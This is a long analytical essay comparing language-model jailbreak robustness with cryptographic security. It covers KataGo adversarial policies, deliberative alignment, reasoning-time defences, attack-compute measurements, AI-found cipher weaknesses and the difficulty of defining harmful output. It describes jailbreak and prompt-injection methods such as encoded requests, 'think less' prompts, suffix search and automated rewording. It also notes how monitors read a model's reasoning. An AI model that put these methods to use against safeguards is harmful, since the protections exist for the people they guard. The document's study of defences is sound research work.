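The best Go programs play far better than any human, but they can still lose to much weaker players. Go should have been an easy place to achieve robustness, because the rules limit what an opponent can do and the programs learn by playing against an opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest public program, when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

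Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, and searching more of them is roughly equivalent to thinking for longer. Increasing the search from about 4,000 positions per move to 10 million reduced the attacker's win rate only to 72%.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training, and the original attacker stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two of their own by attacking the resulting programs. In one of their repairs, the attacker and the program took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type that language models use.

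| Repair | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% attacker had found a new trick that makes KataGo pointlessly give away two stones. Most of the others used variations on the ring that a human would handle in the same way as the original. KataGo had learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea.

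The repairs did make attacks harder. The new attacker in the third row took less than 5% of the computing spent on its target, but it won only 4% of games when the target searched 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computing. In the nine-round process, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing the program, so Tseng and colleagues think faster ways of finding attacks might eventually let training cover enough of them.

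### Reasoning about a written policy

In ordinary safety training, a model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching the rules directly to models that reason in writing before they answer.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives this model safety-related prompts along with the relevant rules, and collects answers whose reasoning refers to the rules. Another model, also given the rules, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to answers consistent with the rules.

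In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take payments that the police can't trace, and writes the request in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code. In its reasoning, the o1 model decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it and refers to the rule against helping with crime. It then refuses. Codes are a standard example of mismatched generalisation, but here decoding the message turns it into an ordinary request, which the model's safety training covers.

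OpenAI (2024) reported in its system card for o1 that the model responded safely to 92% of a difficult set of prompts, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, which answers without this kind of reasoning. But o1 did worse on another test, in which OpenAI told both models never to write a certain phrase and then tried to trick them into writing it through a message from the application's developer. GPT-4o avoided the phrase 82% of the time and o1 only 70%.

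*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used the method to train six open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning written by seven teacher models. Safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students. The students' unsafe answers were closer to the original model's behaviour than their safe answers were, which suggests that unsafe behaviour from the original model had survived the training. The students were also inconsistent. On many of the prompts where they failed, most of eight new attempts were safe. Selecting the attempt least like the original model cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. But an attacker can also exploit this inconsistency by repeating the prompt.

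### More time to think

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes a model more robust. They varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them against the attacks.

| Test | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, with hostile text the model should ignore | Attack success tends towards zero |
| Answering questions from a web page with planted instructions | Attack success falls to zero in most settings |
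| 35 known jailbreaks applied to 60 harmful requests | Robustness rises almost steadily |
| Experts looking for new jailbreaks | Average attempts needed rise from 11.0 to 22.6 |
| Harmful requests reworded by another model | Little evidence of improvement |

Longer reasoning helped most when the rules were clear. In the last test, the attacking model usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which left a question with innocent uses. An answer could be relevant to the original request without clearly breaking OpenAI's policy, and more reasoning about the policy can't settle a case that the policy leaves open.

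Reasoning also gave attackers something new to exploit. A "think less" prompt, which gets the model to cut its reasoning short, worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest, apparently because it got stuck in unproductive loops.

Later studies found further conditions on when longer reasoning helps. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made them less robust when the attacker could read it, presumably because each extra line was another chance to write something harmful. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that longer reasoning helped most in models that were already robust, and that model size did not explain the difference. Even light training on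 attacked data made longer reasoning more useful, so reasoning seems to supplement robustness training more than replace it.

### Capability and robustness in commercial models

The UK AI Security Institute has compared capability and robustness across models, using data from a contest it ran with Gray Swan. In the conference talk on jailbreaks, Davies plotted the models' robustness against their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to break, but R² was only 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the big improvements in robustness to targeted investment in classifiers and robustness training.

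The plot alone can't prove that, because GPQA measures scientific knowledge rather than skill at recognising manipulation, and the other nine tenths of the variation could have many causes. Better evidence is that the institute needed about 30 times as long to jailbreak one model for biological misuse requests as for other harmful requests, although the model was equally capable in both tests.

Newer versions aren't always more robust either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured attack success rates of 5.76% on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on the later Fable 5.1. Part of the rise between the Fable versions came from fewer refusals. Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of a matched set of hostile prompts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. Adjusting for this difference narrowed the gap for an attack that searches through many rewordings, but it did not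 explain why the success rate of simple one-message persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. In Anthropic's own tests, however, Fable 5.1 resisted prompt injection better than Fable 5.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

Attackers benefit from better models too. Zaremba and colleagues' automated attacker was a small reasoning model that analyzed its failed attempts and had up to 25 tries. The study of Anthropic's models found that attacks that adapt in this way succeed far more often than those that don't. Campaigns of 50,000 attempts that only disguised the request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time.

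Automation also makes it easy to start again after a repair. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, rewords its attacks to suit whatever defence it faces. If a developer trains a detector on those attacks, the program can run again against the new detector. Developers can use such programs for training before release, but attackers can still adapt to the defences afterwards. The defences that held up best restricted where an AI agent could get the inputs for its actions, instead of screening for hostile text.

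In 2024 Gleave thought the balance strongly favoured attackers. He said larger models were harder to exploit, but attackers also had more to gain from exploiting them. By 2026 he thought defenders could have the advantage in one important case, stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful projects over many turns. He explained this change in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

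His main reason is that this attack requires much more from the model than an image attack does. An image attack succeeds if the classifier gives one wrong label. Someone building a weapon needs the model to understand the project and cooperate for thousands of tokens without alerting a monitor. Even a jailbroken model tends to discuss the harmful plan in its reasoning, where a monitor can read it. Developers can also retrain an external classifier quickly, so a heavily used jailbreak is likely to be noticed and blocked. Gleave says that finding a universal jailbreak in the best systems takes FAR.AI weeks. UK AISI needed only hours for some of these systems, but it had privileged access.

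This argument fits Davies's evidence because it relies on layers of safeguards, not on models becoming too clever to fool. Greater capability may help indirectly, for example by making monitors better. But the argument also depends on models' plans staying visible in readable reasoning, and Gleave identifies two limits to it. First, many requests have both good and bad uses, especially in hacking. He says that after an OpenAI test agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face, investigators had to use an open-weight model because closed ones refused to help analyse the attack. Second, open-weight models lack the outer layers of safeguards, and FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

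So far, defenders have gained most where they invested heavily and kept control of the model. It is much less clear whether they will keep their lead as automated attackers improve. Howe and colleagues measured the resources attackers and defenders need, but only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Zaremba and colleagues used commercial models that are now two years old, and varied the defending model's reasoning time without making the attacking model more capable. None of these studies strengthens both sides together on a leading model with all its safeguards switched on. That experiment would show which side's resource needs grow faster.

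## How do cryptographers gain confidence in a cipher, and what is missing for language models?

Cryptographers decide in advance how quickly the effort needed for an attack should grow. Language model developers can only measure this growth afterwards, and so far researchers have measured it mostly on small models with a few kinds of attack. Cryptographers can plan for it because of a method that took about a century to develop, starting with a rule about secrecy.

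### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment. Only the key, a short secret, has to stay hidden. Armies lose equipment, and they can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a cipher may take years. Designers can also publish such a cipher and invite strangers to look for flaws.

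Safety training has nothing like a key. A cipher protects a message because the recipient has a secret that the attacker lacks. A chatbot's attackers and customers have the same kind of account, so the model has to tell them apart by what they ask. Providers keep their weights and the details of their classifiers secret, which slows attackers down, but a model is harder to replace than a key. Open-weight models come closest to Kerckhoffs's condition because their whole design is public, and they are the easiest to break.

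Access rules are an exception, because an ordinary login system can enforce them with real keys. For example, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. But a login only controls who can use a model, so it doesn't help when the model is open to everyone.

### Security as a game

Cryptographers also define exactly what it would mean to break a cipher. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced the modern style of definition in 1982. In a common version, an attacker plays a game against a challenger:

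1. The challenger picks a secret key at random.
2. The attacker chooses messages and receives their encryptions, as many as its computing budget allows.
3. The attacker submits two new messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The challenger tosses a coin to pick b, which is 0 or 1, and returns an encryption of m_b.
5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, then guesses b.

An attacker who learns nothing from the encryption will guess correctly half the time, so the measure of success is

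advantage = | P(the guess equals b) − ½ |

The cipher has indistinguishability if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage. For a key of n bits, "efficient" means that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. Designers of real systems often use concrete limits instead, such as an advantage below 2⁻⁴⁰ for any attacker who performs at most 2⁸⁰ operations.

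The definition exposes flaws that a casual test would miss. If a scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way, the attacker can ask for an encryption of m₀ in step 5, compare it with the challenge and win every time. This flaw matters in practice because someone watching a line that carries only "yes" and "no" could soon tell which was which. A secure scheme therefore has to add fresh randomness to each encryption.

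This standard is much harder to meet than a jailbreak test, which covers only the attacks that someone ran. As Nasr and colleagues point out, formal definitions in security typically cover all attackers within a computing limit, whether or not anyone has thought of their methods. One could write a similar game for language models, in which the attacker sends prompts and wins by getting a harmful answer, but nobody can check for harm as reliably as the challenger in the cipher game can check whether two bits match.

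### Reducing a scheme to a hard problem

No one can test every attacker, so cryptographers prove that breaking a scheme would also solve a problem they believe to be hard. A simple encryption scheme shows how this works. To encrypt a 128-bit message m with key k, pick a random 128-bit number r and send

r, F_k(r) ⊕ m

where F_k is AES with that key and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The recipient knows k, so she can compute F_k(r) and recover m. The assumption is that no efficient program can tell AES with a secret key from a function whose outputs are truly random.

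Suppose an attacker wins the game against this scheme with advantage ε. A cryptographer could use that attacker to test whether a sealed box contains AES or a random function. She plays the challenger, gets every value of F from the box, and concludes that the box holds AES whenever the attacker guesses b correctly. If the box holds AES, the attacker is right with probability ½ + ε. If it holds a random function, F(r) is a random mask that hides the message completely, so the attacker can only guess, unless the r in the challenge was also used for another message. With q other messages, the chance of such a repeat is at most q/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ for a trillion messages.

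Her test therefore distinguishes AES from a random function with an advantage of at least ε − q/2¹²⁸. If no efficient program can distinguish the two with more than a tiny advantage, ε must be tiny, and no efficient attacker can break the scheme. This argument is called a reduction. Anyone who trusts AES can therefore trust the scheme, and cryptanalysts can concentrate on AES, whose security the reduction assumes but doesn't prove.

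An equivalent theorem for a language model would show that any successful jailbreak could be used to solve a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. Nobody has proved such a theorem for safety training. Cryptographers have instead used reductions to show that certain filters must fail.

### One more bit

A security parameter is a setting that increases the attacker's work much faster than the defender's. For AES, it is the key length. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who could try 10¹⁸ keys every second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, hundreds of times the age of the universe. The same attacker could try every 56-bit key, the length used in the previous American standard, in less than a tenth of a second.

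Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys. AES with a 256-bit key scrambles the data in 14 rounds, compared with 10 for a 128-bit key, so it takes the user about 40% more work, while a search through all the keys takes 2¹²⁸ times as long. The user doesn't have to know who the attacker is or how the attack will work, provided that no method is much better than trying keys.

Lengthening the key helps the defender less in RSA, an older system that lets people exchange secrets without sharing a key first. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks attacks on RSA, estimates that a 2,048-bit product is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder to factor than an 896-bit one. That is 35 doublings for 1,152 extra bits, or one for every 33 bits. The longer key makes decryption only roughly twelve times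 as much work, so the added length still strongly favors the defender.

### The AES competition

Reductions assume that AES is secure, so confidence in that assumption has to come from elsewhere. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a new standard cipher. It accepted and published 15 designs in 1998, and the rival teams tried to break one another's designs. Cryptographers in the audience found an attack on one cipher, Magenta, during the conference where it was presented. NIST cut the field to five in 1999, chose a Belgian design called Rijndael in 2000 and adopted it as AES in 2001.

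Cryptanalysts continue to attack AES. In 2011 three researchers showed how to recover a 128-bit key with roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key, which would still take trillions of years. Most research is on weakened versions with fewer rounds. The 128-bit cipher has 10 rounds, and the best attacks on seven of them need about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Nobody could collect that many, but the result shows how much safety margin is left. If attacks began to reach eight or nine rounds with realistic amounts of data and computation, users would have a warning before the full cipher failed.

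Language models also face many public attacks, in contests such as Gray Swan's. However, AES has not changed since 2001, so every failed attack on it is still evidence of its security. Developers replace language models every few months, and a new version can be less robust than the old one. Outsiders also can't study the safeguards on closed models the way cryptanalysts study a published cipher. Attacks on language models still succeed, and by late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

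### Does safety training have a security parameter?

Developers have several ways to make a model harder to break by using more compute. One is adversarial training, but in experiments by Howe and colleagues, the compute needed for an attack grew more slowly than the compute used for training. With the example exponent of 0.7 used earlier, a defender would need about 2.7 times as much training compute to double the compute an attacker needs, whereas one more key bit doubles the work of attacking AES. Longer reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts that experts needed against OpenAI's o1 models, but the provider pays for the extra reasoning on every answer.

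Adding layers of safeguards looks more promising. If the layers failed independently, the attacker's work would grow exponentially with the number of layers while the defender's grew only in proportion, much as it does with key length. In practice their failures overlap, because one input can get past several layers. More layers also block more harmless requests, whereas a longer key doesn't lock out anyone who holds it. If each of 128 layers independently blocked 0.1% of harmless requests, together they would block about 12%.

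### Measuring the work of a jailbreak

Even without such a setting, researchers can measure a model's work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. FAR.AI has estimated this in dollars. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations instead, because prices and running times depend on the hardware.

They argue that counting queries hides most of the difference between attacks. A model with N parameters performs about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, so a seven-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer. One step of a gradient search on the same model tests 128 candidate suffixes and needs about 180 trillion operations. A conventional evaluation would count the answer and the search step as one attempt each.

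The researchers tested ten open models with up to eight billion parameters on two sets of harmful requests. The attack that needs the least computing picks from eight known disguises, such as a role-play or a code. Another uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal. The attack that needs the most computing uses the target's weights to search for a nonsense suffix. Each attack had up to ten attempts per request, and another language model judged the answers. The main measure is the average computing used per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half of the requests. The table gives this in trillions of operations for eight of the models, on a set of 200 requests.

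| Model | Known disguises | Rewriting | Suffix search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before post-training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| after preference optimisation | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| after reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
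| Qwen3 4B with safety training by reinforcement learning | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

In the study, more post-training did not always make a model more robust. Tulu 3 was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, and the two later stages undid part of the gain. Known disguises worked on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning and on 90% after the last stage. The developer of a model like this would not know that an earlier version was safer than the one it released unless it tested both.

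Greater size helped mainly against suffix search, the attack that takes more computing. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the computing needed for a suffix search rose twentyfold, while the computing needed to use known disguises rose only 2.8 times. Most of the twentyfold rise comes from the larger model having about 15 times as many parameters, which makes every step of the search take about 15 times as much computing. The developer also needs about 15 times as much computing to answer each customer. Size did add some resistance, since the search succeeded on 73% of requests instead of 99%. But an extra bit of key protects a cipher far more efficiently, because it doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost nothing to the work of encrypting.

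The third finding is that attackers can save money by practising on another model. Suffixes developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed commercial model. Further searching on the small model soon stopped helping. The paper is inconsistent about which model the researchers practised on, so this result needs repeating.

The computing an attack needed also depended on the kind of harm. In the safety-trained Qwen3 model, known disguises needed about five times as much computing for harassment as for cybercrime. Safety training by reinforcement learning raised the overall computing needed for two of the three attacks, but it left some categories of harm easy to reach. For cybercrime, an attacker gained more per operation from the safety-trained model than from the ordinary one. The third attack, suffix search, became much more effective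 after the training, succeeding on 67% of requests instead of 36%, probably because the training had used only prompts in natural language.

All the finite figures in the table are between about 2⁴³ and 2⁴⁹ operations. On one graphics card, a full run of the attacks that needed less computation took between half an hour and an hour for 200 requests, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. Comparing these numbers directly with 2¹²⁸ keys would slightly understate the strength of AES, since testing one key takes many operations.

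These figures can't show how hard the best-protected models are to break, because Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no leading commercial model, no outer safeguards and no attack adapted to a particular defence. "Not reached" means only that ten attempts were too few. The count also leaves out the human work of inventing the disguises, which attackers can now copy, and it counts a vague harmful answer the same as a detailed one. The absolute amounts are also doubtful. By the paper's formula, the judge should need about 32 trillion operations to read one typical answer, but several of the totals are lower. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable.

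The easiest known attack gives only an upper bound on the effort needed to break a model (its work factor), because someone may find an easier one. The same is true of AES, but the two differ in how many people have looked for attacks, for how long, and with what success.

### When the assumptions fail

The account of cryptography so far is somewhat idealised. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard or that AES resembles a random function, and some widely used assumptions have turned out to be false.

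MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. People sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so an attacker who finds a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, can get a harmless file signed and swap in the other. With a fingerprint of n bits, trying about 2ⁿᐟ² files should produce a collision by chance, which is 2⁶⁴ files for MD5 and 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her co-authors published collisions for MD5, and in 2008 another team used the weakness to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust. Wang's group described an attack on SHA-1 in 2005 that needed about 2⁶⁹ steps. A Dutch research institute and Google produced the first actual SHA-1 collision in 2017, in about 2⁶³ steps.

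Software engineers had 12 years between the warning about SHA-1 and the collision to switch to a stronger family of hash functions that was already available. Some failures are more sudden. An attack that takes an hour on a laptop completely broke SIKE, a candidate in a later NIST competition.

A mathematically sound cipher can still be broken if programmers make mistakes in implementing it. An attacker who finds such a mistake can avoid the 10¹³ years it would take to break the cipher itself. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities caused by such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries.

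### AI as a cryptanalyst

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the same model could also find flaws in the algorithms themselves. HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. Claude found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000, with occasional guidance from an Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in the field.

| Target | Part attacked | Earlier attack | Attack found with Claude |
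|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Full scheme, small key size | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | Needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ message pairs and 2⁸⁶ work | Under 2³⁰ messages, under an hour on a desktop |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2⁷⁰ message pairs and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical |

None of these attacks affected a system in use. Claude at first hardly tried to improve on the AES attacks because it considered the task impossible, and a researcher had to send it several encouraging messages. It then found the new method in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. A complete break is much easier to check. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the discoverer of an attack like the one on HAWK can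 share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys.

The attack on HAWK shows that long survival under human attack is weaker evidence of security than it used to be. It also shows how a precise definition of security helps after a failure. Anthropic could quantify both the damage and the remedy, which is to double the key length to keep the same security. Longer keys would make HAWK much less appealing, but they were known to be enough against this attack. After a jailbreak, a developer can't calculate how much extra training would restore the old level of protection.

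AI has also sped up attacks that need no new mathematics. In 2020 a team set a factoring record with a 250-digit number, using about 2,700 years of processor time spread over tens of thousands of machines (*RSA-250 Factored*, 2020). After six years, the record was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The first of these new records was an 862-bit number, about as strong as a 74-bit key for a cipher like AES, according to *New RSA number factored*. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then used Claude to factor an 896-bit number and published the two primes on his website, where anyone can multiply them to check (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, and the job took ten days and about 30 years of processor time (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

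At that rate, factoring a 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum size today, would take about 10¹² years on one such processor. But the estimate assumes that attackers have no better algorithm. In November, Google DeepMind's agents found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA, though not larger keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December, reports that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting the software won't remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They reported the flaws to the US government, restricted access to the findings,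 and withheld their methods and the names of the affected systems. After a briefing, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote in a post that people should assume the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If he is right, the figure of 10¹² years may be far too high.

### How cryptographers replace a weakened scheme

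Cryptographers already had an alternative in post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers and which NIST has been standardising for about a decade. Anthropic and OpenAI said the new flaws do not affect these standards, and they now plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. The US government had already brought its deadline for federal systems forward from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

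The replacements also have uncertainties. Two of the main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November a panel of cryptographers assessed separate results from Anthropic in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. The algorithm's running time grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, where n measures the size of the lattice, instead of exponentially.

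If we ignore constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies n^(log₂ n) by 2¹⁷, but multiplies 2ⁿ by 2²⁵⁶. A security parameter would be far less useful if the work of an attack grew at the first rate. But the constants matter enormously. At the sizes in actual use, the panel estimated that the attack would need well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, so older attacks remain better, and even those are far out of reach. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding more lattice components of a fixed size, not by increasing n. The panel advised people to continue the move, and expected researchers to improve the attack.

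It also recommended designing systems so that operators can quickly replace any one scheme (crypto-agility). The protocol behind secure websites already allows this to some extent. A browser and a server agree on their algorithms at the start of each connection, so the operator can add a new one and later withdraw the old one without rebuilding the website. Hybrids add protection by deriving one key from two schemes based on different mathematics. If the two are combined soundly, an attacker has to break both.

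Replacing a cipher can't protect messages that someone has already recorded, and the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Similarly, releasing a new version of an open-weight model doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

A developer that hosts its own model can update a classifier for all its users in days, while banks and governments need years to change their encryption. But developers lack a well-tested alternative to switch to when a defense fails. When researchers found weaknesses in SHA-1, engineers could adopt a hash function that nobody had broken. A developer whose safety training fails usually trains the model on more examples or adds another detector, and both can fail for the same reasons. Filtering the training data is a different kind of protection, since a jailbreak can't extract knowledge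 that the model never acquired, but it is still too new to be well tested.

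## Can harmful output be defined precisely enough to secure a model against it?

Before anyone can prove that a system is secure, someone has to state what it must never do, in terms precise enough to check. Programmers can do this for memory errors. Suppose a program sets aside a buffer, a block of memory that starts at address a and holds 256 bytes. The rule "no write outside this buffer" means that every address w at which the program stores the buffer's data must satisfy

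a ≤ w < a + 256

A computer can test this at every write, and the answer doesn't depend on who is running the program or why.

A comparable rule for a chatbot might be "no help to a weapon-maker". To apply it, a program would have to decide whether the user is making a weapon, whether the answer is accurate enough to help, and whether the user could have found the same information in a library. It can't determine any of these from the text of the answer. Cryptographers' security games avoid such questions because the challenger only has to compare two bits.

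### What image researchers could define

Two position papers from 2025 argue that this makes language models harder to secure than image classifiers, which nobody has managed to secure either. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, start from a general definition of robustness. For a model f and an input x, the worst an attacker can do is

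max over x′ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x′))

where C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use and d measures how much the output has changed. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad. A mathematical proof of robustness, called a certificate, shows that it is no worse than some limit.

For the CIFAR-10 photographs, C and d are easy to write down. C(x) contains every image within the 8/255 limit, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. Nobody has a satisfactory version of either for a chatbot. Schwinn and colleagues list further differences, summarised here.

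| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A wrong label | Harmful output, on which developers and raters disagree |
| What the attacker may change | Each pixel, by a small amount | Anything |
| Automated attacks | Generally reliable | Weaker than skilled people |
| Test data | Standard collections | Mixtures of different kinds of harm |
| Access for researchers | Usually the whole model | Often only a commercial service |
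| Evaluation | Shared frameworks | Different settings in each study |

Automated attacks have improved a good deal since then, but most of the other differences remain.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why attacks on language models have no natural limit. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and an image classifier answers "dog", the answer is correct, so researchers had to limit how much an attacker could change the image to make the problem meaningful. But bomb-making instructions from a language model are unwanted whatever the prompt was, so every possible prompt is a potential attack. Some prompts still need to be excluded, because a user who pastes in a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it will get harmful output but learn nothing. Researchers have no agreed standard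 for which prompts to exclude.

Without such a limit, experimenters also lose a useful check on their tests. An image attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, so if it fails, the experimenter knows the test is faulty. An attack on a language model can fail even when the attacker may write anything, and the experimenter then can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

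Schwinn and colleagues' other main complaint is that tests confuse a model's robustness with its developer's policies. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid this. Those models may copy text without any attack, so their low scores reflect a design choice. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a partial remedy, which is to score each system by the same criteria with and without an attack. A model that copies text on request would do badly both times, and the difference between its scores would show how much the attack had added. The criteria still depend on somebody's view of what is harmful.

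### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Even a developer that sets its own policy has trouble turning it into rules about text, because much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, with both good and bad uses. For example, companies pay security professionals to hack into their systems and report the weaknesses. After restoring public access to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic described the four categories that the model's hacking classifiers are supposed to tell apart.

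| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
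| Benign use | Secure programming, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

A hired tester and a criminal might ask for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, in exactly the same words. Anthropic says the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A better classifier can't solve this, because the text doesn't contain that information. Users can say who they are, but false claims of authority are a standard part of jailbreaks. Even the prohibited category includes methods that defenders use regularly, such as ways of avoiding detection. Anthropic prohibits them because it thinks they help attackers much more than defenders.

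The categories also shift as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would give an attacker nothing, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A rule about harm therefore has to depend on the user, the user's authority, the date and what other tools are available, whereas the buffer rule depends only on an address.

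Biology has the same difficulty. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A drug company or someone planning a murder could ask about either process.

### The safety margin

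Anthropic deals with the uncertainty by blocking some requests that it believes are harmless, which it calls a safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). As a simplified example, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for how dangerous it looks. Harmful requests normally score above 0.5, but the developer blocks everything above 0.2. If an attacker disguises a request for an exploit and its score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the classifier still blocks it. If the attacker disguises a routine bug-hunting request and its score falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the request gets through, but it was probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and it classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

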